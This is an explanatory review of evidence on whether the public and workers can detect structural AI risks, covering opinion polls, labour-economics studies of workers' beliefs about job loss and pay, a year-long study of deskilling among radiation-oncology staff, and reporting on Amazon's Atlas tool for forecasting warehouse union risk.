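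Both polls could be right despite the gap of 40 percentage points, because their questions differed. "Big Tech" brings to mind search engines, shopping and social media as well as AI, while the Morning Consult statement was one of 16 criticisms of AI companies. People agreed most often that AI products had spread misinformation (39%) and threatened jobs (38%). Fewer agreed that the companies' products had been or would be used for mass surveillance (30%) or that there was a real risk of human civilisation ending (20%).

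People seem more likely to mention power when a pollster suggests it as a motive. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports a May 2026 survey that offered 2,064 US adults a range of reasons why AI companies might encourage people to use AI. Large majorities chose gaining more power and replacing workers, while fewer chose scientific progress and making tasks easier. These answers cover two structural concerns, but respondents didn't have to explain how replacing workers might give companies power.

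In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster describes young Americans in focus groups who fear that AI is shifting power and control from workers and job applicants to employers. They may be experiencing this loss of bargaining power themselves, but focus groups are too small to show how common the view is. Power was also part of one of the 13 themes in YouGov's open-ended interviews, though the participants had volunteered to chat to an AI interviewer and did not represent the population.

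People who say they fear losing control can also mean different things. Verasight found in June 2026 that 48% of respondents worried that AI would make them lose control over decisions that affect their lives, while 72% expected fewer job opportunities. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, job loss, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse were among the most common fears, and many people described AI that "takes control".

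Some of those people may have been picturing a machine uprising. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Gradual disempowerment can happen without an AI system seizing control, so people who fear AI taking control don't necessarily recognise that risk. To find out whether they do, pollsters would have to ask how they think control would be lost.

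Polls also show little agreement about whom to trust with overseeing AI, though many voters seem to see the power of technology companies as a problem. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a 28-point swing since 2019 from fear of government towards fear of technology companies. Yet when Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

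### Trusting the chatbot but not its maker

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran the 2023 vote on AI safety, has since surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. According to CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. While 55% trust chatbots, about 34% trust the companies that make them.

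The comparison with politicians is weaker than it sounds. In CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people agreed or disagreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Someone might agree and still want a representative they can vote out. Agreement may also reflect dissatisfaction with politicians more than confidence in AI. In the Morning Consult poll, Laughlin found that Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly, although more people distrusted than trusted each.

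The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in companies could mean that people understand power concentration quite well. They may find a product useful and still worry about what its owner could do with so many customers, much as residents of a town might value the jobs its only employer provides but resent that employer's influence over the council. If so, people can see a structural risk in AI without having had a bad experience with it.

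A company that trains a chatbot can change it at any time, so anyone who relies on the chatbot also relies on the company. Even if half of the people who trust a chatbot distrusted its maker, they could still give that maker more influence every day by relying on the chatbot. Relative disempowerment would also be easier if many people were willing to let AI make political decisions. A participant in CIP's 2023 roundtable feared that governments would rely on AI because it made better decisions, but people who welcome that change would not report it as a loss.

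People may still want to keep the final say. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an August 2026 survey, found that Americans were fairly comfortable with a role for AI but not with it making the final decision. CIP's samples were international, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A better question would be whether people would accept an AI system's decision if no person had the authority to overrule it.

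### Why worry is not identification

Identifying a risk means saying what is changing and why, in enough detail for others to check. A survey respondent who agrees that AI will reduce jobs has not done this, because the pollster supplied both the harm and the cause. Even if 79% of both bank staff and bus drivers correctly expect AI to reduce jobs, a regulator still doesn't know which bank has stopped hiring or which bus company now uses software to set its rotas.

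Many respondents who expect AI to eliminate jobs are probably not drawing on their own work. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey of 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos in which 56% thought AI was unlikely to replace their own job within five years, and only 11% thought it very likely. Someone who thinks their own job is safe can consistently expect other people to lose theirs, but is probably basing that forecast on the news or on friends' experiences. Labour market records can help to show whether such fears prove right.

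Politics also affects survey answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Lack of confidence rose by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. If so, the rise in distrust is poor evidence that the public has noticed AI companies capturing their regulators.

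The countries where people use AI most at work also do not appear to be the most worried. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of employees in India and Nigeria used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. In the Public First poll, Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, with Indians also near the top, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. People in fast-growing economies may have more to gain from AI, and the workplace survey over-represented educated city dwellers in Nigeria. Even so, the pattern does not fit a simple theory that people come to fear structural risks by using AI.

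The answers a survey offers can change which risk comes first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. Without the two electricity options, job losses would probably have ranked higher. The Delphi panel had 24 broad categories, CFR's respondents had four named answers and Morning Consult's had 16 criticisms, so comparing the rank of power concentration across them is almost meaningless.

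Similar percentages from expert panels and public surveys can measure different things. The Delphi panel's 18% is an average probability of catastrophe by 2030, while Morning Consult's 20% is the share of people who agreed that AI companies' products pose a real risk of ending civilisation. If everyone in a group gave disaster a 10% chance, the average would be 10%, yet they could all disagree that disaster is likely. If a fifth were certain of disaster and the rest gave it no chance, the average probability and the share who thought it likely would both be 20%. A fair comparison would need the same measure and the same definition of catastrophe for both groups.

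Pollsters could also ask workers and their managers the same factual question, such as whether anyone can still overrule the software. Comparing the answers would show whether workers had noticed anything their managers had missed.

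## Workers' beliefs about jobs and pay checked against records

Nobody can yet check poll answers about whether AI will reduce employment, but labour economists can check narrower beliefs. They ask workers how likely they are to lose their jobs this year, or what another employer would pay them, and then compare their answers with records. Workers are good at predicting job loss but bad at estimating what other employers would pay, which matters because their bargaining power depends largely on what they could get elsewhere.

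### Who will lose a job

Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, provides some of the best evidence that workers know things outsiders can't see. He used 26,640 answers from 3,467 households in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of people over 50 and their spouses. Interviewers asked people with jobs for the percent chance that they would lose their job within 12 months. About two years later, they asked whether each person still had the same job and, if not, when and why it had ended. Hendren counted only involuntary losses within the 12 months, not resignations or retirements.

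He then estimated this equation:

*U* = α + β*Z* + Γ*X* + ε

*U* is 1 if the person lost the job and 0 if not, *Z* is the person's stated chance of losing it, and ε is everything left unexplained. *X* stands for facts an insurer could find out, such as age, industry, occupation, wage and years in the job. The coefficient β measures how much a worker's own answer adds to those facts in predicting job loss.

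Hendren's estimate of β was 0.084, with a standard error of 0.007. People whose stated chance of losing their job was 10 percentage points higher were about 0.8 points more likely to lose it. Adding people's medical conditions to the facts he accounted for barely changed the result. The coefficient was still about 0.07 when he compared people's answers with their own answers in other years, so the result doesn't just reflect some people always having less secure jobs.

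Families also acted on workers' expectations of job loss. The spouses of people who put their chance of losing their job above 50% were about 2 percentage points more likely to have recently started work than the spouses of people who put it at zero. This is a large difference, because only 3.9% of spouses started work in a typical two-year period. In a second survey, households cut their food spending by 2.7% in the one to two years before someone became unemployed.

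The stated chances were far too high, averaging 15.7% when only 3.1% of people lost their jobs. Hendren points out that random error tends to push up answers about rare events, since nobody can answer below zero, though people may also have been too pessimistic. His coefficient implies that someone who said 50% was about 4 percentage points more likely to lose their job than a similar person who said zero. About 1.9% of people who said zero lost theirs, so roughly 94 out of 100 people who said 50% would have kept their jobs. An official who investigated every such warning would mostly find nothing, but comparing average answers across workplaces might show which ones to investigate first.

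Workers' answers predicted job loss up to two years ahead, which is early, though not compared with the timescale of gradual disempowerment. People who lost their jobs within a year of an interview had rated their risk of job loss about 20 points higher than everyone else did. Those who lost them in the following year had rated it about 9 points higher.

### Why insurers can't sell cover

Hardly any company sells private insurance against losing a job, which Hendren attributes to workers knowing more about their own risk than insurers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy pays $10,000 to anyone who loses a job within a year. An insurer offers it to 100 workers who look identical in its records. Ninety have a 1% risk and ten have a 21% risk, so the average is 3% and the insurer must charge $300 each to break even.

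The 90 safer workers know they will get back only $100 on average. They might pay extra for peace of mind, but if they would pay at most 60% extra, or $160, they will refuse a $300 policy. The insurer would then have to charge the ten riskier workers $2,100 each. If some of those ten know they are safer than the others, they may drop out too, and the price would have to rise again.

In Hendren's data, workers seemed willing to pay roughly 60% above the cost of their own risk for insurance against job loss. To cover the riskier people who would buy the same policy, they would have to pay at least 77% above that cost on average. The smallest workable markup is 336% in a second estimate, which needs stronger assumptions. Making customers wait six months before they could claim would not solve the problem. A company called PayCheck Guardian tried to sell such policies in 2008 and gave up in 2009.

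Workers therefore pass the test of access. They have evidence that is missing from the files, and it is good enough to make a market for unemployment insurance fail. But knowing more than an insurer is fairly easy. Hendren did not compare workers with their managers, who decide on lay-offs and may know about them much earlier. Workers also did not have to explain why their jobs were in danger. A clerk who notices that her boss has stopped inviting her to planning meetings can make a good forecast that she will lose her job without knowing whether the cause is new software, a lost contract or a merger.

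### What another employer would pay

*Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) tested economists' usual assumption that workers know roughly what they could earn elsewhere, using questions added to a representative German survey in 2019. Interviewers asked employees to imagine that they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation, and then asked whether the new job would pay more, the same or less, and by how much.

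The researchers linked the answers of those who consented with official wage records. As a benchmark, they used the pay of colleagues who had left the same employer between 2015 and 2019 and been unemployed before starting their next job. The unemployment suggests they had not left by choice. Some firms had few leavers, so the researchers adjusted the averages so that one or two unusual cases would not distort the result.

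Workers at a firm whose leavers gained 10% expected a raise from leaving that was about 1 point larger than workers at a firm whose leavers gained nothing. If their beliefs were accurate, the difference would have been 10 points. The estimated slope was 0.107, where 1 would mean accurate beliefs. Jäger and colleagues also used machine learning to predict each person's pay elsewhere from a much wider set of job moves, and got a slope of 0.091. They call this anchoring, because people's estimates of pay elsewhere stay too close to what they earn now.

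A hypothetical machine operator earns €3,000 a month and could earn €3,300 at another firm. With a slope of about 0.1, she thinks she could earn only about €3,030 elsewhere. A raise to €3,050 would look generous to her, although she could earn €250 more by leaving. If AI then spreads through her occupation and other firms would pay her only €2,700, her estimate falls to about €2,970. Her best alternative has dropped by €600 a month, but she thinks it has dropped by about €60.

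She has therefore lost most of her bargaining power with hardly any sign of it, because she judges the market by her own wage, which hasn't changed. This example goes beyond the evidence, since the German slope comes from comparing workers at different firms in the same year, not from following the same workers as their alternatives got worse.

Workers made the largest mistakes in low-paying firms, where accurate beliefs would have helped them most. At a firm about a quarter of the way up the ranking by how well firms pay, workers underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by about 10 percentage points. It is less clear whether German workers are too pessimistic overall. Their estimates were on average 6.3% below what departing colleagues got, but 5.5% above the machine learning predictions. On the second measure, workers in high-paying firms overestimated what they could earn elsewhere,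 so they may not realise how dependent they are on their employer.

Workers also misjudged how their pay ranked within their occupation. Just over half placed it between the 40th and 60th percentiles, when only a fifth belonged there. They did better at estimating the typical wage in their occupation. When it was 10% above their own, they put it about 4.7% above. Workers at firms with high staff turnover, and those who had changed jobs fairly recently, still anchored their estimates to their own pay.

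Workers' beliefs about pay improved considerably when they were told a single figure from the records. In 2022 the researchers ran an online experiment with 2,468 full-time employees in Germany and told about half of them the average wage of similar workers. Among those told, people who had underestimated that wage by 10 percentage points raised their estimate of what they could earn elsewhere by about 5 points. A 10-point rise in that estimate made people 2.6 points more likely to say they would quit and 4 points more likely to say they would ask for a raise. People stated these intentions in the same sitting, and nobody checked whether they acted on them.

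Even so, the experiment suggests a useful role for unions and other workers' organisations. The machine operator could not have learned what other firms pay by watching her own workplace, but a union that collects pay slips from 50 employers could tell her. Jäger and colleagues also argue that mistaken beliefs can weaken workers, since employers can hold down pay if their staff wrongly think they couldn't find a better job. In that case, correcting the belief shows workers that they have lost bargaining power and restores some of it.

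### When risk rises for everyone

Hendren's result is mostly about who is in danger at a given time. A structural risk is more likely to show up as rising danger for a whole occupation or country, which people are slow to notice. *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du, Monninger and colleagues, 2025) uses a monthly survey of about 1,300 US household heads that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run since 2013. The survey includes questions about the chance of losing a job within a year and of finding a new one within three months.

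On average, people's answers moved with the labour market. The correlation with what happened over the following three months was 0.68 for finding a job but only 0.37 for losing one. Some errors were unavoidable, since hardly anyone could have predicted the lay-offs of early 2020. Du and colleagues therefore also compared people's answers with forecasts from a statistical model. For each month, the model chose from about 600 data series available at the time and forecast the next three months. They also used older surveys to estimate what people would have said about their job risks as far back as 1978.

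When the model's forecast of job losses rose by 1%, people's own estimates rose by about 0.31%. For the chance of finding a job, their estimates rose by 0.51%. If the risk of losing a job doubled, people would behave as if it had risen by about a quarter. Du and colleagues suggest that people are slow to learn about the wider economy, and that recessions endanger some workers much more than others, so not everybody has reason to react.

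Workers with less education lost their jobs considerably more often than graduates, but gave quite similar estimates of their chances of losing them. When the pandemic began, less educated workers were especially likely to underestimate the coming lay-offs. So people seem to know when their own job has become less secure, but not how risky jobs like theirs are compared with others.

The model often selected households' answers in another survey as useful predictors, including whether they had heard good or bad news about jobs and whether they planned to buy a car or other expensive goods. The public's answers therefore contained information about the future, even if people did not use it fully in their own forecasts. They may have improved the predictions only a little, because the full model only slightly outperformed one that relied on past rates alone.

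Together, these studies suggest that workers know more about their own jobs than about the wider labor market. A worker sees whether her manager is avoiding her, whether orders are falling and whether the new software can do her tasks, but she doesn't see wages at firms she has never applied to, or how many people across the country are noticing the same things. Averaging more workers' answers helps only if their errors differ, because it doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share, such as anchoring and slow adjustment.

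Recruiters and union negotiators see many employers, and a freelance translator may have 20 clients in a year. They are probably better placed to notice a change in the market than an employee who has spent 15 years at one firm. Researchers could test this by asking them the questions the German employees answered.

### Blaming machines, trade or migrants

A worker can predict a lay-off correctly and still blame the wrong thing for it. Earlier automation, through robots and older software, is a useful precedent for AI because it hit many of the same workers as foreign competition. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) cites an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. It also cites studies in which exposure to automation increased support for right-wing populist parties and for limits on trade and immigration.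 This could mean that people blame foreigners for losses caused by automation, but they may have had other reasons for their votes.

Ladreit tested the idea with 2,977 Americans in 2022. Everyone read a short article about a food company that was laying off 20% of its staff. Some read a version that gave no reason for the layoffs, while others read that machines would take over part of the production. Participants then rated several policies, including tariffs and immigration restrictions.

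Some participants said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition. When the article gave no reason for the lay-offs, they supported tariffs and immigration limits more than other participants did. When it attributed the lay-offs to machines, this extra support disappeared. These participants apparently tended to blame foreigners until told otherwise. Ladreit concludes that some of the hostility to trade and immigration after automation comes from mistakes about the cause.

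The experiment can't show how many people wrongly blame trade for lay-offs. The group studied included workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, and they would be right to blame trade. A worker may also want a tariff without blaming trade. He may know that a robot replaced him but prefer a tariff because he can imagine a politician passing one.

Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes research by Baobao Zhang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which learning about automation did not change Americans' views on trade or immigration, or make them keener on retraining. According to Ladreit, Zhang's participants did correct their beliefs about the threat to jobs. This suggests that people can learn what threatens jobs without changing their political views, so those views are a poor guide to what people think the threat is.

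A paper presented at a seminar at INET Oxford, an economics research institute, compares workers in different occupations and industries across 94 regions in 10 European countries. Its abstract reports causal evidence that people blame migrants for risks that come from technology and trade. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* uses a 2022 Italian survey on how people see the risks to jobs, instead of inferring their views from their politics. It presents evidence against the view that blaming the wrong cause is a rational choice, and favours an explanation based on social status.

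With AI, workers could make the opposite error. Politicians and journalists now talk about AI so much that workers may blame it for lay-offs caused by high interest rates or a bad product. Employers may also blame AI because it makes them look better than admitting that sales fell. A worker's description of what happened would be more useful than her theory about why. If she can say which tasks moved from her team to software, and in which month, someone else can check the company's records.

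Ladreit also found that participants did not see automation as particularly unfair, and were more likely to think lay-offs were justified when machines were the reason. People who consider a change legitimate may not report it as a harm, even if they correctly identify its cause. Reading about the machines also made participants more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

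### What workers expect from AI and what has happened

By October 2026, many workers were also worried about their own jobs. In the US survey *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace their job in the next ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This reverses the usual pattern, in which new machines mainly threatened routine manual work.

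Workers seem to be roughly right about which jobs are exposed to AI. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures of which occupations AI could affect and finds that they increasingly point to well-paid ones. But these measures estimate only whether AI could do the tasks, not whether employers will use it for them. White-collar workers may also have learned about the threat from news coverage of the same research rather than from their own work.

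Whether the fears had come true by September 2025, when that review appeared, depended on where people worked. US companies that adopted AI had cut their hiring of junior staff aged 22 to 25 by 13%. On online freelance platforms, demand for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20 to 50%. In Denmark, the economic effects were smaller than 1%. A freelance translator therefore had good reason to expect AI to reduce her work, but there was little evidence yet to support the same fear in a Danish office worker.

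None of this properly tests the accuracy of the fears recorded in 2026, because they cover the next ten years and the review's evidence stops in 2025. No published study appears to check individual workers' forecasts about AI against what later happened to those workers. Hendren's method would suit such a study well. Researchers could ask people to estimate their chance of losing work to AI within 12 months, link the answers to payroll records, and ask employers which tasks they had automated. They would have a first result in little more than a year.

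Economists' forecasts can be compared with the public's, though they can't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical forecasts of the US economy made between October 2025 and February 2026 by 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median person in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030. Yet each group expected only a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, about what an ageing population would produce anyway.

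In polls, most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. This is weak evidence that the public sees something economists miss, because when both groups had to forecast the same number, their typical answers were much alike. People may expect AI to destroy many jobs and other work to replace them. They may also have started from today's figure and adjusted too little, as the German workers did with their wages.

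The economists were far from certain. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, an article in a trade magazine for personnel managers, reports that the median forecast kept unemployment at around 5% in mid-century. But when economists had to assume rapid progress in AI, their forecasts for 2050 varied very widely. At the low end (the 10th percentile), fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work, compared with a little over 60% today. Workers are poor judges of the job market, but on this question experts have no reliable answer to compare theirs with.

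Hendren's workers were good at judging their chance of losing their jobs, but asking about that doesn't reveal the fall in junior hiring. An office might have 100 staff, of whom ten leave each year and are normally replaced. If the manager buys an AI system and stops hiring, the office will shrink to 70 people in three years without laying anyone off. Every employee who put her chance of losing her job at zero will have been right. The people who lose out are young applicants, whom no survey of employees would reach. Like the claims handlers in the earlier insurance example, the staff could still have reported that hiring had stopped, if someone had asked them.

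## Field studies of AI, monitoring and skill loss at work

Researchers watch people work with AI systems and interview them to learn whether they have lost skills or their say over decisions. Payroll records can show that an employer has stopped hiring, but they don't capture these changes. Workers in these studies noticed a good deal about their own tasks and judgement but knew much less about the software used to monitor them, some of which became public only through leaks and legal disputes.

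### A year with AI in a cancer service

Radiation oncologists need a treatment plan that delivers enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed staff at a five-site North American hospital system through their first year of routinely using a commercial AI planning tool. RadPlan, the paper's pseudonym for the tool, drafts a plan that clinicians review and adjust.

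The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers ran 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 "think-aloud" sessions, in which people described their reasoning as they worked. They spread the interviews across the year so they wouldn't have to rely on what people remembered at the end.

The tool was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, the plans were slightly better and staff said they felt more confident. But after a few months some clinicians began to worry. One senior oncologist said that his intuition was "rusting" and that he sensed at once that something was wrong with a complex plan less often than he used to. A dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version.

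Ehsan and colleagues call these changes in behaviour asymptomatic because standard performance measures miss them and they do not immediately alarm anyone. The dosimetrist was exploring fewer alternatives, but the hospital's figures did not show this because she made no errors and her plans stayed within acceptable limits.

Speed figures can improve while skill declines. Suppose a treatment plan took 10 hours before the hospital had AI and takes 8.5 hours with it. If a dosimetrist would now need 11 hours without AI, the hospital still records 8.5 hours and discovers the extra hour only when the software fails.

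About six months in, the worries became more concrete. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand, and one said she would struggle to keep up with her cases if the hospital took RadPlan away. Ehsan and colleagues call this later stage chronic harm. Some staff also feared that managers would come to see them as expensive supervisors for the software, though this did not happen during the study.

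### Had the clinicians really lost skill?

The paper's claim of "demonstrable deskilling" is too strong because the researchers had no independent measure of skill. Their only check was an informal workshop exercise in which two dosimetrists made a plan without AI. It took them longer than it used to, but people working in front of colleagues may be slow for other reasons. The study also had no comparison hospital without the tool. The evidence is mostly quotations, and their attribution is a little careless, since some are credited to a 13th and a 14th physicist when the paper lists only 12.

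Other research makes a real decline in skill plausible. Ehsan and colleagues cite evidence that endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, have got worse at working without AI. In the experiments on fractions and reading described earlier, people also scored lower after losing access to a chatbot they had used for only a few minutes. Neither result establishes whether these clinicians lost skill, which would have required testing them.

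The clinicians had reasons to report a problem. Many thought AI would sideline or replace them, and one had already used records of how staff handled the AI's suggestions to argue that the hospital needed two physicists on each shift. But they also had a reason to keep quiet, because it is embarrassing to admit that you approve radiation plans too quickly. That makes the admission more convincing than a general complaint about AI.

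The researchers may also have influenced what people reported. In one discussion, a remark about losing clinical instincts led participants to describe near-misses they had never connected with declining skill. They may have found a shared problem by comparing experiences, as the women who met to discuss Carmita Wood's case did. Or the discussion may have given them a theory, which they then fitted to their memories. Asking everyone to list recent near-misses before anybody mentioned skill would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

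During the year, Ehsan and colleagues also added a feature to RadPlan that showed who had made each decision and why. Clinicians said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to follow it blindly. This was probably good for patients, but it means that clinicians in the later interviews were describing a tool that already included a partial remedy.

Some clinicians in the study noticed a change that did not show up in the performance figures at all, while one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. But the clinicians took months to notice, by which time some of them may already have lost skill, and most of their colleagues remained complacent. A few months is very early compared with the decades that gradual disempowerment might take, but late given that the hospital could have timed some unaided plans before installing the software and repeated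 the exercise every two months.

Workers' ability to notice skill loss may not last, either. The senior oncologist could compare his judgement with what it had been before RadPlan, but a new dosimetrist will have no such memory. Ehsan and colleagues think the erosion is likely to affect newer staff who never fully learned to plan by hand. Once the experienced staff retire, the hospital may have nobody who can tell that skills have been lost.

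Some staff had habits that could become better measures of skill. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another organised a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet would be easy to score, but people might get better at predicting the output simply by coming to plan the way the software does. Unaided plans would be a better test, especially if the person judging them didn't know who had made them or when.

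### Who decides and who has to explain

Skill loss becomes a question of power when staff can no longer judge whether the software is wrong, or take over from it. Workers can more easily see authority move to the software than notice their own loss of skill. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used such software for at least three months. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where participants demonstrated how they used it.

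The six doctors still made the final decision. Automated systems decided whether to approve loans, and the five bank employees had to explain the results to customers. For the other five workers, who ranged from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director, software scheduled the work or made recommendations that became the expected course of action.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where a worker is still accountable for a decision that software now makes. This is a small example of the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear on a much larger scale. A loan officer needs no technical training to report that he used to decide on loans and now only tells applicants the result.

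He may not know why the system refused a customer, though. Inability to explain the software's decisions was one of the problems raised in the interviews. He may not even know whether AI is involved, because Lee and colleagues included systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. A refusal he blames on AI could come from a rule a manager wrote years ago. The researchers chose the three fields because they expected differences between them, so the interviews can't show how common each arrangement is.

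### Monitoring and union drives

Fairwork (2024), a research team at Oxford University, studied AI and robotics in Amazon's British warehouses with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. The team interviewed employees and concluded that the technology isolates workers and makes union organising harder, according to 404 Media's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Isolate Workers, Impact Union Organizing, New Report Finds*. Fairwork also found that the technology can put workers at mental and physical risk.

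Workers are well placed to describe isolation, a structural change, because they know whether they still get to talk to anyone during a shift. But Fairwork needed help from both management and labour. In its report, it credits Amazon's managers with arranging site visits and sharing information, and thanks organisers from the GMB, a British union. A company that expects criticism could refuse to let researchers in.

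Teke Wiggin of Northwestern University studied Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted on joining a union in 2021. According to The American Prospect (2025), Wiggin used dozens of interviews and freedom of information requests to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections. The union lost the vote by 1,798 to 738, and the magazine treats this result as proof that Amazon's surveillance and discipline are highly effective.

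The Bessemer union vote is limited evidence about the effect of monitoring. People vote against unions for many reasons, and fewer than half of the 5,867 eligible workers voted against this one. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers would need to compare Bessemer with similar warehouses that had less of it.

An example from Wiggin's study shows why interviews alone may not be enough. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon relied on an automated personnel system that denied workers accommodations they needed, then later switched to human review in ways that discouraged them from unionising. A worker could see that the company had refused her request and then become more helpful, but she could only guess why.

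Reiber and colleagues reviewed 142 documents about union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including workers' accounts, legal files and reports of leaked company documents. They counted 95 instances of employers using technology against organising and sorted them into the four tactics named in the paper's title. Surveillance was the most common tactic in each case, with 33 instances in total.

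These numbers do not show how often employers in general behave this way, because the researchers chose cases where earlier reporting had found that technology mattered. They also did not seek employers' side of the story. The first author had helped organise the union at Boston University, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible source of bias. Still, three different kinds of employer used similar methods, so the problem is not limited to warehouses.

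### Amazon's forecasts of union activity

Garfield Hylton, who works in Amazon's warehouse near Coventry, has long known that the company records every product he scans and the seconds between scans. Breese (2026), in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, reports that he did not know about Atlas until he heard about it from the GMB union. Atlas is an AI tool that forecasts how likely the staff of each warehouse are to unionise or disrupt work. Hylton could see the scanner and the targets based on its data, but nothing in his work showed him that the forecast existed.

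According to Amazon's internal documents, Atlas scores each warehouse from 100 to 900 for its risk of union activity, with lower scores meaning greater risk. The scores draw on "hundreds of data points", including Reddit posts, answers to internal surveys and past industrial action. The documents describe higher scores as "better" for the company's leaders. Managers can use the results to plan staffing and reduce the risk of union activity.

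The scores help sort warehouses into five tiers. Fong (2026), in *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words*, explains that Tier 1 is for sites with active union campaigns. Tier 2 is for sites with scores between 200 and 300, which Amazon expects to reach Tier 1 eventually. The documents list 16 warehouses in Tier 1, two in Britain and the rest in the United States and Canada.

Workers at Coventry would hardly be surprised to find their site in Tier 1, since they went on strike in January 2023 and the GMB lost a vote on formal recognition there by 28 votes in 2024. The Tier 2 list would be far more useful to a union, because it covers sites where discontent has not yet become a campaign. An employee at one of these sites may think few colleagues share her complaints, while her employer has compared her warehouse with all the others and concluded that many do.

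Amazon therefore has a broader view of its workers' discontent than the workers have themselves. If it responds before discontented workers find one another, they could lose bargaining power without knowing they had any. It is not known how often Atlas is right or whether it has ever stopped a union drive.

Amazon denies that Atlas is for countering unions or monitoring individuals. It told Breese that the tool works only at site level, that the company does not track individual employees' opinions or union membership, and that the aim is to find out where staff need more support. The documents seem to support the claim that the tool works at site level. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) opens with an accusation that Amazon ranks employees by how likely they are to form unions, but the scores it then describes are for warehouses.

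Amazon's statement about its aims is harder to accept as a complete answer, because the documents treat union activity as a risk to reduce. The same act can also support staff and discourage a union. If a manager fixes a broken fan because the site's score has fallen, the warehouse becomes more comfortable and workers have one less reason to organise. Fong reports that training materials told managers not to threaten, interrogate, make promises to or spy on staff during a union drive. The materials also encouraged managers to seek out informal leaders with influence over their co-workers.

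Some coverage has also overstated the geographic scope. LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*, a news list for trade unionists, links to a Computer Weekly article of 4 November 2026 with a headline describing Amazon as tracking union activity "globally", but Breese's account of the documents mentions forecasts for three countries.

### How hidden monitoring becomes known

The public learned about Atlas, Amazon's forecasting system covering three countries, because Unifor, a Canadian union, filed a complaint about Amazon's conduct in British Columbia. Amazon's documents came out in public hearings, with no order to keep them secret, and Unifor gave them to Fong. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that the province's Labour Relations Board had already certified the union at a warehouse near Vancouver after finding that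 Amazon had broadly interfered in the union drive. The dispute over local interference exposed a system that workers there could not have discovered by comparing their own experiences.

Earlier systems became public through leaks. In 2020, the Amazon-owned grocery chain Whole Foods was scoring its 510 stores for union risk on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and employee "loyalty". Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* attributes this to Business Insider, which had seen documents and spoken to at least five people who knew about the tool. The same year, Recode's *Leaked confidential Amazon memo reveals new software to track unions* described another system. Employees may have leaked these documents, but shop and warehouse workers probably had no access to them.

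Union contracts may provide a more regular source of information if they require employers to disclose the tools they use. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed unionised US workers about their experiences with contract terms on these tools. Such a survey can show how the terms work for people who know about them, but it can't measure hidden monitoring, because members may not know that their employer monitors them. It also leaves out workers without a union, who have no such contract.

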